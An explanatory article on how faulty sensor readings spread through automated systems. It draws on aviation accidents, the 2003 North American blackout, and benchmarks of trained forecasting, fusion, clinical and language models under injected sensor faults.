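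A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 after its left vane also gave a false reading. *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the error spreading in a similar way. The control column shook, the captain's displayed speed fell from 170 to 156 knots, and the displayed minimum speed rose to 9 knots above the real airspeed.

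Boeing announced in 2019 that MCAS would turn on only if both vanes agreed, would activate only once in response to a false angle, and would never move the stabiliser further than a pilot could counter with the control column. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which of them is wrong. MCAS can stay off when they disagree, but correcting an airspeed requires knowing which reading is right. The new limits on MCAS also do not address the other four rows of the table.

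### Qantas 72

The Airbus A330 compared readings from three angle-of-attack sensors, yet faulty data from one unit still reached the controls. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending out data with spikes. These units supply speed, altitude, angle of attack and orientation to other systems. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the unit's processor had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another, such as labelling an altitude as an angle. The investigators could not establish why. The unit marked its false air data as valid, and none of its built-in tests checked for this kind of mix-up.

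For most quantities, the A330's flight control computers used the middle of the three sensor values, which a single bad sensor cannot shift very far. They treated the angle of attack differently because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong, making the middle value wrong even though sensor 1 is correct. The designers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and added several rules to protect it from spikes.

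The computers compared the three values 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. If sensor 1 or 2 differed even briefly, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds and ignored new readings from those two sensors. They then took one fresh average without comparing it with sensor 3 or applying the usual limit on sudden changes.

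This worked for a long spike, because the computers had rejected the unit before the hold ended. It also worked for a single short spike, which was over by then. But if a short spike started the hold and a second one was present exactly when it ended, neither protection applied. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with this sequence:

| Time after the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
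|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 seconds | A short spike, then normal | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before the spike |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, the average of the two |
| After 1.6 seconds | Normal | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The limit on sudden changes normally reduces the effect of a spike, but once the computers had accepted the false value, it slowed the return to the true one. Two protective functions responded to the apparent stall, one with 4° of elevator movement and the other with 6°, and the computers added these into a single 10° command. The command lasted about 1.8 seconds, although the second spike had needed to last only 0.4 seconds beyond the hold to trigger it.

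The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.

Another check then wrongly identified a flight control computer as faulty. Each of these computers has two channels that calculate the same command and compare results. The channels sample the data at slightly different times, which normally makes the comparison more robust. During the spikes, this timing difference made their results disagree, so the system recorded a fault in the computer. Control passed to other computers, which ran the same rules on the same data. Less than three minutes after the first dive, a sequence of at least four spikes caused a second, smaller dive. During that dive,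 the accumulated computer faults switched the aircraft to a simpler control mode. Because this mode lacked one of the two protective functions, the elevator movement was limited to about 6°.

In the two minutes before the first dive, the autopilot disconnected and the crew got contradictory warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast. Speed and altitude fluctuated on the captain's display but stayed steady on the first officer's display and the standby instruments. The crew correctly concluded that the captain's display was unreliable, and he flew by the other instruments, but the flight control computers were still using data from the faulty unit. One message identified the inertial part of that unit, but none identified the air data part, which was sending the false angles, and none indicated a problem with the flight controls. The ATSB considered the crew's actions timely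 and appropriate.

The designers reviewed, simulated and tested the system in 1991 and 1992 without finding the gap. The gap is hard to find by adding one spike at a time, because the error depends on a second spike and its timing. This was the only dive of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The spikes occurred on three flights in 128 million hours of unit operation. One was an earlier flight in 2006, with the same unit in the same aircraft, and no dive followed.

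Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off both parts of a faulty unit, then changed the software. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the new version, which still averages sensors 1 and 2 but without the 1.2-second hold. The new software also monitors how each sensor's values fluctuate over time and can reject an erratic unit for the rest of the flight. Under the old rules, a unit could produce any number of short spikes and still be included in the average. Qantas had the first version of the new software in its A330s by November 2009.

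### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. Parts of the United States had no power for four days. Bad data had disabled one of the tools that could have warned of the danger, but it did not cause the blackout on its own.

The tool was a state estimator at the Midwest ISO (MISO), the organisation that monitored grid reliability for utilities including FirstEnergy in Ohio. A state estimator calculates voltages and power flows across the whole grid, using measurements from some parts of it and a model of the network that includes which lines are in service. MISO used the results for contingency analysis, which simulates what would happen if another line or power plant failed.

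The wrong input was the status of a line. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and together carry 100 units of power. In a model with both in service, each carries 50 units. If one is actually out, the meters show 0 and 100, and no set of voltages in the model can match those readings. The estimator then finds no solution, or one with large residuals.

This happened to MISO twice that day, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Two lines were out of service, but nobody had set up the automatic link that would have passed their status to the estimator. No sensor was broken. The fault was in the data path, and it had the effect of a frozen value. Meanwhile, FirstEnergy had separate troubles:

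| Time | MISO | FirstEnergy and its region |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | The estimator's result does not fit the measurements, because the model includes a line that is out | |
| 13:00 | An analyst corrects the status and gets a good result, but forgets to turn the automatic runs back on | |
| 13:31 | | A large power plant, Eastlake 5, shuts down |
| 14:02 | The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio fails, but stays in service in the model | |
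| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working around this time |
| 14:40 | Staff notice that the estimator is off and restart it, but it finds no solution | |
| 15:05 | | A first major line hits a tree and shuts off |
| 15:29 | A phone call establishes that Stuart-Atlanta is out | |
| 15:32 | | A second line hits a tree |
| 15:41 | Contingency analysis works again | A third line hits a tree |
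| 16:04 | Automatic operation is back | |
| 16:06 | | The large-scale cascade begins |

Unlike the software on the two aircraft, the estimator detected at 12:15 that something was wrong, and a person found the faulty input within 45 minutes. The repair caused the longer gap. To work on the problem, the analyst had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and then went to lunch with it still off, believing that everything was working again.

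Finding the error took longer the second time. At 15:09 a system engineer suspected the Stuart-Atlanta line, but a MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service. The engineer spent the next 20 minutes looking for a solution with the line's status still wrong in the model, until the operator called PJM, the neighbouring grid organisation.

When investigators simulated that afternoon with and without the Stuart-Atlanta line, power flows on FirstEnergy's lines hardly changed. The line mattered only because outdated data on its status disabled the estimator. An engineer who ranked inputs by their physical effect on Cleveland would have put it near the bottom.

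In FirstEnergy's control room, the alarm software apparently got stuck on one event while new data queued up behind it. The main server failed at 14:41, and the alarm program moved, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08. They thought they had solved the problem and did not check with the operators, but the alarms were still frozen. Some paper charts kept scrolling with the pens stuck at the last valid measurement.

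FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to tell operators that its alarm software had failed, so they took the lack of alarms as a sign that all was well. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the industry's reliability council, found that more than 90 minutes passed before they suspected the software. In the meantime, callers from a neighbouring utility, a nuclear plant and MISO reported signs of trouble, but the operators discounted them because their own screens showed none. The system was still collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO, but staff there missed the indications of line failures because they had to look up each one by hand to find which line it belonged to.

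The physical cascade began when the three FirstEnergy lines, carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits, touched trees that had grown too tall. The loss of each line pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The Task Force blamed the overgrown trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its operators' poor awareness of conditions, and inadequate diagnostic support from organisations such as MISO. OGJ's *Task force* (2004), a trade-press summary, also lists a lack of reactive power, which helps keep voltages up.

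A working estimator might have helped. Simulations showed that after the first line failed at 15:05, some further failures would have loaded other lines beyond their emergency limits. A prompt analysis could have revealed this an hour before the large-scale cascade, though it is uncertain whether anyone would have acted on it. The Task Force also reports that a contingency analysis at MISO showed several hundred violations around 15:00, some of them on FirstEnergy's system, which MISO's operators discussed with PJM. FirstEnergy did not routinely run such analyses, and did not run one after losing Eastlake 5.

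The remedies were also broad. The Task Force called above all for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. MISO later completed its estimator, which had still been under development that August. NERC prepared a requirement that companies regularly report the status of lines and plants, which some had been reporting only once a day. FirstEnergy had decided before the blackout to replace its control software.

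### What carries over to trained models

The same input problems can affect a trained model. If a model received the left-hand airspeed, altitude and stall margin from Lion Air 610 as three inputs, all three would contain the error from one vane. If a filter like the one on the A330 screened the model's inputs, a badly timed spike would get through in the same way. A trained forecasting model with an outdated map of the grid has the same bad input as MISO's estimator, but it may produce a confident forecast instead of the visible mismatch the estimator produced.

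MCAS's response to the faulty reading does not generalize to trained models. MCAS had a fixed threshold, so its reaction to a given reading was predictable. A trained model might learn from other inputs that a high angle of attack is implausible at 300 knots, or it might rely on the faulty input more heavily than MCAS did. We cannot tell from these accidents which is more likely, and their failure rates do not apply to trained models either.

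Repairs also differ. Airbus could trace the recorded elevator movement back to the spikes, find the rule that let them through and replace it. A trained model usually has no single rule to replace. Engineers can retrain it or add a check on its inputs, but retraining may also change how it handles correct data.

### The three paths compared

| | Lion Air 610 | Qantas 72 | 2003 blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
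| First fault | A constant bias in one vane | Short spikes from one data unit | An outdated line status |
| Path | One value fed several functions | A second spike passed through a gap in the filter | The estimator could not produce a valid result |
| Weak point in the checks | The alert comparing the vanes was missing | The software skipped the comparison for one sample | Staff left the estimator off after a successful detection |
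| What people faced | Many warnings about symptoms | Contradictory warnings, then a dive | Missing analyses and silent alarms |
| Time to intervene | About 11 minutes | About 2 minutes before the first dive, none during it | Nearly 4 hours |

More time did not lead to a better outcome. The Qantas crew had the least time and landed safely, mainly because the A330's error was brief and its design limited the damage. The aircraft's system rejected the unit if a spike lasted over a second. Below 500 feet, one of the two protective functions acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the other worked only at high speed, so the same spikes could not have caused such a dive close to the ground. MCAS had no comparable limit on how often it could act on a false reading.

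The cases also differ in how much correcting the first fault would have fixed. On Lion Air 610, a corrected vane would have restored the captain's speed and altitude readings, stopped the shaking and ended the MCAS activations, although the pilots would still have had to return the stabiliser to its proper position. On Qantas 72, good data from the faulty unit would have prevented further dives, but the fault messages about the flight control computers could have remained. In Ohio, the correct line status would have restored only the estimator. The alarms would still have been frozen and the trees too tall, because those were independent faults that happened to coincide with the bad data.

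## Do trained models contain a bad input or spread it?

The three accidents involved fixed rules, so they do not show whether a trained model would have handled the same bad data better or worse. When researchers feed false readings to trained models, some are almost unaffected and others perform worse than guessing. A model's accuracy with working sensors does not predict which will happen.

Suppose two thermometers always agree in the training data, and a model reports the temperature as a weighted sum of the two. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 3 and −2 all give a perfect result. If the first thermometer later reads 1° too high, the three versions are off by 0.5°, 1° and 3°. Because all three fit fault-free data equally well, how much a sensor's error affects the output is partly a matter of luck unless the training or testing includes faults.

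### A simulated cascade in 21 forecasting models

TS-Fault, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, covers 21 forecasting models, from simple formulas to large pretrained networks. Its six datasets contain measurements of electricity transformers, electricity consumption and weather, and each has 7 to 321 channels. Each model receives the last 336 readings of every channel and predicts the next 96.

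The benchmark applies four types of fault at five levels of severity to six datasets, which makes 120 configurations. Each configuration has 20 pairs of windows, with one clean window and one containing the fault in each pair. The benchmark compares the forecasts from both windows with the same true future.

| Fault | What the injector does | Median rise in squared error | Cases with at least a tenfold rise |
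|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Adds a brief event to the data and distorts its timing | 3.7% | 0 |
| Broken relation | Adds one event to several channels, with the wrong timing, strength or direction | 0.1% | 0 |
| Regime change | Alters the trend, cycle and noise, and deletes blocks of readings around the change | About 18,000% | 537 |
| Cascade | Passes the error of a faulty root channel to other channels | About 1,400% | 347 |

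In the cascade test, the injector first looks for channels that help to predict others. It checks how much the forecast of one channel improves when it also uses the history of another. The most helpful channels become the roots, and the channels they help to predict become the downstream ones. Each root then gets a drifting bias, saturation, coarse rounding or a frozen value. Finally, the injector adds part of the root's error to each downstream channel:

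added error at time t = γ × Σ k(ℓ) × r(t − Δ − ℓ)

Here r is the root's error, γ is the gain, Δ is the delay and ℓ counts the time steps beyond the delay. The weights k(ℓ) are proportional to e^(−ℓ/h), so the effect fades at a rate set by h. Suppose a root reads 10 units too high for one hour, with a gain of 0.5, a delay of three hours and an h of two hours. If the weights add up to 1, the downstream channel reads 2.0 units too high three hours later, then 1.2, then 0.7 and so on, for a total of 5. The injector also deletes some downstream readings, especially where the added error is large.

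The 347 tenfold failures make up 55.5% of the 625 combinations of model, dataset and severity in the cascade test. Because the benchmark squares the errors, a tenfold rise means that the typical error is about 3.2 times as large. The median rise of 1,400% corresponds to a factor of about 3.9. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Squared error on clean data | Median rise in the cascade test | Typical error grows by a factor of |
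|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.73 | 8% | 1.04 |
| TCN, a convolutional network | 0.87 | 57% | 1.3 |
| N-BEATS, a stack of simple layers | 0.45 | 465% | 2.4 |
| Naive forecast, which repeats the last value | 1.24 | 2,100% | 4.7 |
| PatchTST, a transformer | 0.55 | 2,900% | 5.5 |
| iTransformer, another transformer | 0.53 | 3,400% | 5.9 |
| TimesFM, a pretrained model | 0.52 | 10,200% | 10 |

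Zhao and colleagues also ranked the models by accuracy on clean data and by robustness across all four faults. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.544, so the more accurate models tended to be less robust. However, the robustness ranking uses the percentage rise in error, which puts accurate models at a disadvantage because they start from a smaller error. For example, the naive forecast is the least accurate of all 21 models on clean data but ranks fourth for robustness, even though its average error on faulty data is six times that of N-BEATS, which ranks seventh.

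Comparing the errors themselves avoids this problem. In the cascade test, the correlation between the clean and faulty rankings was 0.055, which is practically zero. Clean accuracy is therefore almost useless for predicting which model will do best in this test, but this does not mean that accurate models have to be fragile. The pretrained models had the largest increases in average error, in both absolute and relative terms.

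### What the cascade test measures

The test cannot show that models spread an error from one channel to others, because the injector had already corrupted the downstream channels. The naive forecast repeats each channel's own last value, so it cannot carry an error across channels, yet its squared error still rose by 2,100%. PatchTST also processes each channel separately, and it did only slightly better than iTransformer, which combines them.

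The broken-relation test addresses the question more directly because it targets the relation between channels. It raised the median error by only 0.1%. Perhaps the models made little use of those relations, or the added events were too small to matter. A cleaner experiment would corrupt only one channel and measure the forecast error in the healthy ones.

The cascade test measures how well a model performs when several of its inputs are already wrong, as they would have been with the captain's data from Lion Air 610.

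The LSTM probably resists bad inputs because its internal state can only take values between −1 and 1, which limits the effect of even an extreme input. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the recurrent state smooths out the fault. Many newer models subtract the recent average from the data and add it back to the forecast, so a history that is 5 units too high produces a forecast that is about 5 units too high. Resistance alone does not make a forecast good, because a forecast that ignored its inputs would also be unaffected by a faulty reading.

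The size of the errors also depends on where the injector places the faults. It places more of them in windows where the pattern changes, the data fluctuate a lot, or a reference model's forecast depends heavily on the readings. The faults are synthetic, and the results describe faults at bad moments rather than typical ones.

### One faulty sensor among healthy ones

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) corrupted one sensor at a time and left the others clean. Its benchmark, MuViS-C, covers virtual sensors, which are models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from other measurements. One of the nine datasets, for example, uses a wristband's pulse, skin and motion sensors to estimate heart rate. The study applied ten types of fault to every sensor, at 20 levels of severity. Most of the faults could shift a reading by up to three standard deviations.

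The table gives the typical error of three models on two of the datasets. The faulty-sensor columns are averages over all sensors, faults and severities.

| Model | Heart rate, all sensors healthy | Heart rate, one faulty | Tyre temperature, all sensors healthy | Tyre temperature, one faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN, a convolutional network | 2.4 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 11.4 |
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 9.5 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
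| TST, a transformer | 6.9 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 8.2 |

For heart rate, a faulty sensor more than doubled ModernTCN's error but raised XGBoost's by only 30%. ModernTCN was still the better choice, since its error with a faulty sensor was smaller than XGBoost's with all sensors working. For tyre temperature, XGBoost was the better choice when a sensor was faulty. ModernTCN's error then exceeded the 8.3 degrees from always guessing the average temperature.

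Averages can also hide a serious weakness. XGBoost's average error for tyre temperature rose by only 19%, but at the lowest severity tested, at least one combination of sensor and fault more than doubled its error, making the model no better than the constant guess. Every model in the benchmark did worse than the constant guess in at least one setting.

On a dataset from a simulated chemical plant, most models stayed within 1% of their normal error. But XGBoost had little accuracy to lose there, because even with healthy sensors its error was only about a quarter smaller than that of the constant guess.

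### Cameras, lidar and radar

A model that combines very different sensors often depends much more on one than on another. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) compares object detectors for vehicles by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and correctly classifying objects. Its own detector scored 0.674 with cameras and lidar, and only slightly less, 0.645, with lidar alone. With cameras alone, the most robust detector in the comparison, UniBEV, scored 0.35, about half of 0.674.

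Removing a sensor is a milder test than corrupting it if the software registers that the sensor is missing. Many detectors place the features from two sensors side by side and pass them to the next layer. According to *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), when a lidar failure fills the lidar half of these features with zeros or false values, the combination is unlike the training data and the error spreads to later layers. The paper proposes a gate that multiplies each feature by a learned factor to reduce the influence of corrupted ones, but the gate calculates these factors from the same features, including the false ones.

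*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar imbalance between cameras and radar. Disturbances in the camera images spread through the detectors and greatly worsened object detection and distance estimates. Attacks on the radar generally did less harm, partly because the software often filters radar data and weights it by confidence before combining it with the images. The study used deliberate attacks, which can be more damaging than ordinary faults of the same size.

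It is hard to tell from published scores which design is best. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes that benchmarks for cameras and lidar differ in how they corrupt the data, how severely they do so, and how they score the result. The paper therefore bases its claims only on detectors that its researchers ran under the same conditions.

### Clinical models and misplaced weight

For medical data, Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, built a model with a more explicit way of limiting bad inputs. It predicts whether a patient has an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and laboratory tests. Each input produces its own estimate μ, with a variance σ² and a reliability weight r between 0 and 1. The model combines them as

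fused estimate = Σ wμ / (1 + Σ w), where w = r/σ²

An input's share of the result is w/(1 + Σ w), where the 1 represents a neutral starting assumption. A low reliability weight or a high variance therefore reduces the input's influence.

The researchers then corrupted one input at a time. The model had not been trained on corrupted inputs. They blurred the X-ray and added noise to it, added noise to the ECG, or replaced the laboratory values with random numbers. The results below are for the most severe corruption. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With all inputs intact, the model's AUROC was 0.758.

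| Input | AUROC when corrupted | AUROC when missing | Reliability weight, intact → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.757 | 0.685 | 0.55 → 0.57 |
| ECG | 0.745 | 0.728 | 0.45 → 0.51 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.769 | 0.766 | 0.37 → 0.11 |

The mechanism worked as intended for the laboratory tests, sharply reducing their weight. But the model did just as well without the tests, so the mechanism had little performance to preserve. The X-ray was the most important input, yet blurring it made almost no difference, perhaps because even a blurred image shows the outline of the heart.

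One weakness was that the ECG received the most weight when it was noisiest. Its reliability weight fell under mild and moderate noise but rose above its original level under severe noise, when the estimated variance also fell. The average values of w imply that the ECG's share of the fused estimate grew from about 7% to 12%. The damage was limited, however, and using even the noisy ECG was better than leaving it out.

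The team also tested a model that uses hospital records, physiological measurements, X-rays and text to predict death within 48 hours. Severely corrupting one input reduced its AUROC from 0.869 to 0.842 on average. Corrupting records or measurements did much more harm than corrupting images or text. The researchers altered features that other software had already extracted, so the test does not show how a faulty bedside sensor would affect feature extraction.

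Results from intensive care suggest that many signals can be removed one at a time with little effect on a model's predictions. *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (2026) tested this on 663 patients with four recorded signals, removing one signal at a time before predicting length of stay. The AUROC with all four was 0.737. Removing blood pressure lowered it to 0.708, while removing any of the others made almost no difference. But the experiment tested only missing signals, and a missing blood pressure signal is a much easier problem than one that reads 15 mmHg too high.

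### Training with missing or corrupted inputs

The obvious remedy is to train the model on faulty inputs. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) reports that a camera–lidar detector trained to withstand noise in either source kept its accuracy on clean data. Brandt and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off when they applied three methods to the transformer TST.

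Sensor dropout sets randomly chosen channels to zero during training, so the model learns to work without them. Adversarial training uses an algorithm to search for the small input changes that cause the largest errors, and trains the model on the changed inputs. In fault pretraining, a network first learns to reconstruct the original readings from inputs with gaps, offsets or noise, and the researchers then train the estimator on top of it. The table shows how each method changed TST's error on average over the nine datasets.

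| Training method | Change in error, all sensors healthy | Change in error, one sensor faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor dropout | +27% | +10% |
| Adversarial training | +33% | −3% |
| Fault pretraining | +20% | −11% |

All three methods made the model more robust by the benchmark's relative measure, because a fault now raised the error by a smaller percentage. But with sensor dropout, the model's actual error with a faulty sensor went up, and the percentage fell only because the model was already less accurate when all sensors worked.

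Judging by these averages, even fault pretraining would reduce overall error only if a sensor were faulty more than half the time, because it makes estimates from healthy data worse. But this calculation treats every unit of error as equally harmful, and a designer may gladly accept slightly worse estimates every day to avoid a single disastrous error. The result also depends on the task. Fault pretraining made battery-charge estimates more accurate with and without faults, but more than doubled the error in heart-rate estimates when sensors were healthy.

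Sensor dropout is much more useful when something else detects the fault. If software then replaces the faulty channel with its average from the training data, the dropout-trained model's error rises by only 3.4%. Dropout simulates this kind of replacement rather than an undetected frozen or biased sensor.

How much accuracy a model loses on complete data after training with missing inputs may depend on the share of training examples that are complete. Brandt and colleagues chose uniformly among all possible sets of working sensors, so only one training example in 63 was complete with the wristband's six channels, and about one in four million with a racing car's 22. Palo and colleagues left half of the examples complete when they trained their mortality model to handle missing inputs. Its AUROC rose from 0.786 to 0.812 with missing inputs and did not fall with complete inputs. The tasks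 and models also differ, so the share of complete examples is only one possible explanation.

More elaborate methods do not always help. In *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), three specialised methods for missing medical inputs did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *MuteBench* (2026), a benchmark of physiological data, found that filling gaps with a generative model improved classification of heart recordings when a stretch of signal was missing, but did little when a whole channel was absent.

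### When a fault changes the decision

A larger forecast error matters only if it changes what someone does. *A Risk Evaluation Framework in System Control Subject to Sensor Degradation and Failure* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) simulates this for a ticket gate in the Nanjing metro. Eleven light sensors detect a passing person, and a neural network sorts the pattern into one of seven types, such as a person with a suitcase, a wheelchair user, or two people passing on one ticket. The type and the walking speed determine how long the gate stays open.

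Each sensor can get stuck at 0, as if nothing blocked the light, or at 1, as if something always did. The researchers simulated all 22 faults and estimated the consequences for 10,000 passengers a day. With sensor 3 stuck at 0, the network misclassified about 7% of passengers, or nearly 700 a day. In most of these cases, it mistook a person without luggage for one with a backpack, which had no consequences. The expected harm was about one complaint and between one and two unpaid fares a day. The published tables cover only faulty sensors, so some of the misclassifications may also occur when all sensors work.

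Sensor 1 mattered far more, and the kind of harm depended on how it failed. When it was stuck at 0, about 16 of the 100 daily fare dodgers got through undetected. When it was stuck at 1, none got through, but the gate closed too early on some people, which led to about ten complaints a day. A single classification accuracy figure would not show this difference.

Two faults together could be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. With sensor 2 stuck at 0, fewer than two fare dodgers got through, but with sensors 1 and 2 both stuck at 0, the number rose to 56. Each sensor had partly made up for the loss of the other. But when both were stuck at 1, there were no more complaints than when only sensor 1 was. Testing one sensor at a time would have missed the rise in fare dodgers and overestimated the complaints from the combined fault.

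These are predictions, because the real gates were too new to have had a sensor failure. Although the gate acts without a person in between, the method also applies to decision support. It needs a table of how often each fault changes the recommendation and an estimate of how much harm each wrong recommendation does.

Sometimes it is better to respond to a sensor fault by changing the decision than by improving the estimate. *A Decision Risk Assessment and Alleviation Framework under Data Quality Challenges* (2024) simulates a steel plant that uses temperature and humidity readings to set the airflow in a cooling tower. Too little air ruins the steel, and too much wastes energy. With working sensors, the cheapest policy was to supply 2.7 times the calculated airflow. When the outlet thermometer failed, software estimated its value from the other readings, with an error of up to 2.75 °C. The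 best policy for that worst case was 5.9 times the calculated airflow, so the plant could keep running only with a much larger safety margin.

### Language models that read sensor data

Language models can now turn sensor readings directly into advice, but there is little evidence on how they handle a false reading among true ones.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on 60 scenarios with readings from several sensors. When one reading exceeded its safety limit, the models recognised the danger almost every time. When several readings were high but each was still below its limit, they consistently failed to give a precautionary warning. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so newer models may do better. The study tests whether models can combine readings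 that are all meant to be accurate, so it doesn't show whether they can spot a faulty one.

*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) tested language models on cases where a user's statement conflicted with sensor data that were always correct. Numerical readings had almost no influence on the models' answers. The paper attributes this to the numerical format rather than to a general tendency to discount sensors. Such a model would be immune to a faulty sensor only because it ignores numerical readings, including correct ones. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that language models diagnosed faults best from summary statistics instead of raw readings.

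*Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (2026) counts changed decisions, although its "sensors" are models that read written records. Fixed rules use the models' output to allow or deny a request. Noise in the records wrongly turned a denial into an approval in 13 of 21,000 test verdicts. All 13 came from three records with contradictory statements about an approval. Both selections of input fields that the study tried included the approval field, so switching between them could not prevent the error.

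A test of language models with physical sensors would also have to separate the model's mistakes from harm that no model could have avoided. *Alpha* (2026), a test system for simulated robots that language models control, addresses this with matched runs that start from the same random conditions. If every competent controller would fail after the same fault, the failure is not due to the language model. Without such a comparison, a bad result may only show that the fault destroyed information the task required.

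## Why do backup sensors and voting sometimes fail?

A false reading may mislead a trained model, so engineers often install several sensors for the same quantity and compare their readings before the data reach the model. This works well if the sensors fail independently, but it can fail badly if one cause affects several sensors or if the software counts the same measurement twice.

### Means, medians and votes

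Suppose three thermometers measure a liquid at 10 °C, and one fails and reads 40 °C. The mean reading is 20 °C, but the median, the middle value, is still 10 °C. If a second thermometer also fails and reads 40 °C, the median rises to 40 °C, which is further from the true temperature than the mean of 30 °C.

Statisticians measure a method's resistance to bad readings by its breakdown point, the smallest share of readings that, if wrong enough, can push the result arbitrarily far from the truth. A single bad reading can do this to the mean, however many sensors there are. For the median, it takes two bad readings out of three, or three out of five. No method that treats all sensors alike can do better, because a majority of matching false readings looks the same as a majority of matching true ones.

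The median of three sensor readings can still be correct when two of the sensors fail. If one thermometer reads 40, another reads −20, and the third correctly reads 10, the median is 10. Independent faults can cancel out in this way, but faults with a common cause often push the readings in the same direction.

The median is also slightly less precise than the mean when every sensor works. For three readings with random, normally distributed errors, its standard deviation is about 16% larger.

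Another approach is to reject any sensor whose reading is too far from the mean of all three. If the readings are 10, 40 and 40, and only the 10 is correct, the mean is 30. The correct reading is 20 away from the mean, while the two false ones are only 10 away. Whenever two readings match, the third is twice as far from the mean, so no threshold can reject the two false readings without also rejecting the correct one.

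### XL Airways Germany 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew was checking the aircraft's systems in flight as XL Airways Germany prepared to return it to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease. David and Sartorius (2011), who both worked at the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, describe its investigation in *Hands across the sea*.

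The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering them. Water got into two of the sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, and froze during the cruise. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft heats the vanes outside but not the interior of the sensors, and the maintenance manual required tape over the gaps around them before washing.

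Albright (2016) quotes the BEA's findings that the vanes stuck at 4.2° and 3.8°, normal angles for cruising. They stuck at almost the same time and in almost the same position, so the monitoring system gave no warning.

About 40 minutes later, the crew slowed the aircraft at around 3,000 feet to check the automatic protections against stalling, although Airbus's manual specified 14,000 feet for this check. As the aircraft slowed, its real angle of attack rose, but the two frozen sensors kept reporting a cruising angle and the protections never activated. The frozen angles also distorted the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays, so the limit the crew was waiting to reach kept falling in proportion to the aircraft's speed.

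The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning at 99 knots. The captain added thrust and pushed the nose down, but by then the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up. The automatic trim stopped working when the flight controls switched to a simpler mode, and the captain did not use the manual trim wheel. The nose rose to more than 50° above the horizon. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

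The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the switch to the simpler mode also resulted from comparing sensors. The aircraft was rolling and pitching so sharply that its airspeed readings differed, and the system classified the difference as a failure of all three air data computers.

One comparison did reveal the original fault. The aircraft's computers calculated its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and by subtracting the fuel used from the take-off weight. The frozen sensors made the two results differ, and the message "CHECK GW" (gross weight) appeared on a cockpit screen. The second calculation did not depend on the vanes, so this comparison could detect a fault that comparing the vanes with each other had missed. The crew did not notice the message, and it referred only to the weight, not the sensors.

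The protections failed because the sensors had frozen, but the crash had other causes too. David and Sartorius point to the crew's improvised check, the crew's lack of training for such flights, and the lack of regulations for flights without passengers.

### When the software rejects the correct sensor

In a similar incident six years later, an Airbus A321's computers rejected the only one of its three angle-of-attack sensors that was right. The plane was climbing out of Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board when the other two sensors froze at about 4.5°, according to the German accident investigation authority (BFU, 2015).

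That angle was at first below the limit that activates the stall protection. But the limit falls as the aircraft flies faster, and it had dropped to 4.2° by the time the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The frozen reading was now above the limit, so the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, and the commander had to pull the stick fully back to level off. At Perpignan, the same kind of fault had disabled the protections instead.

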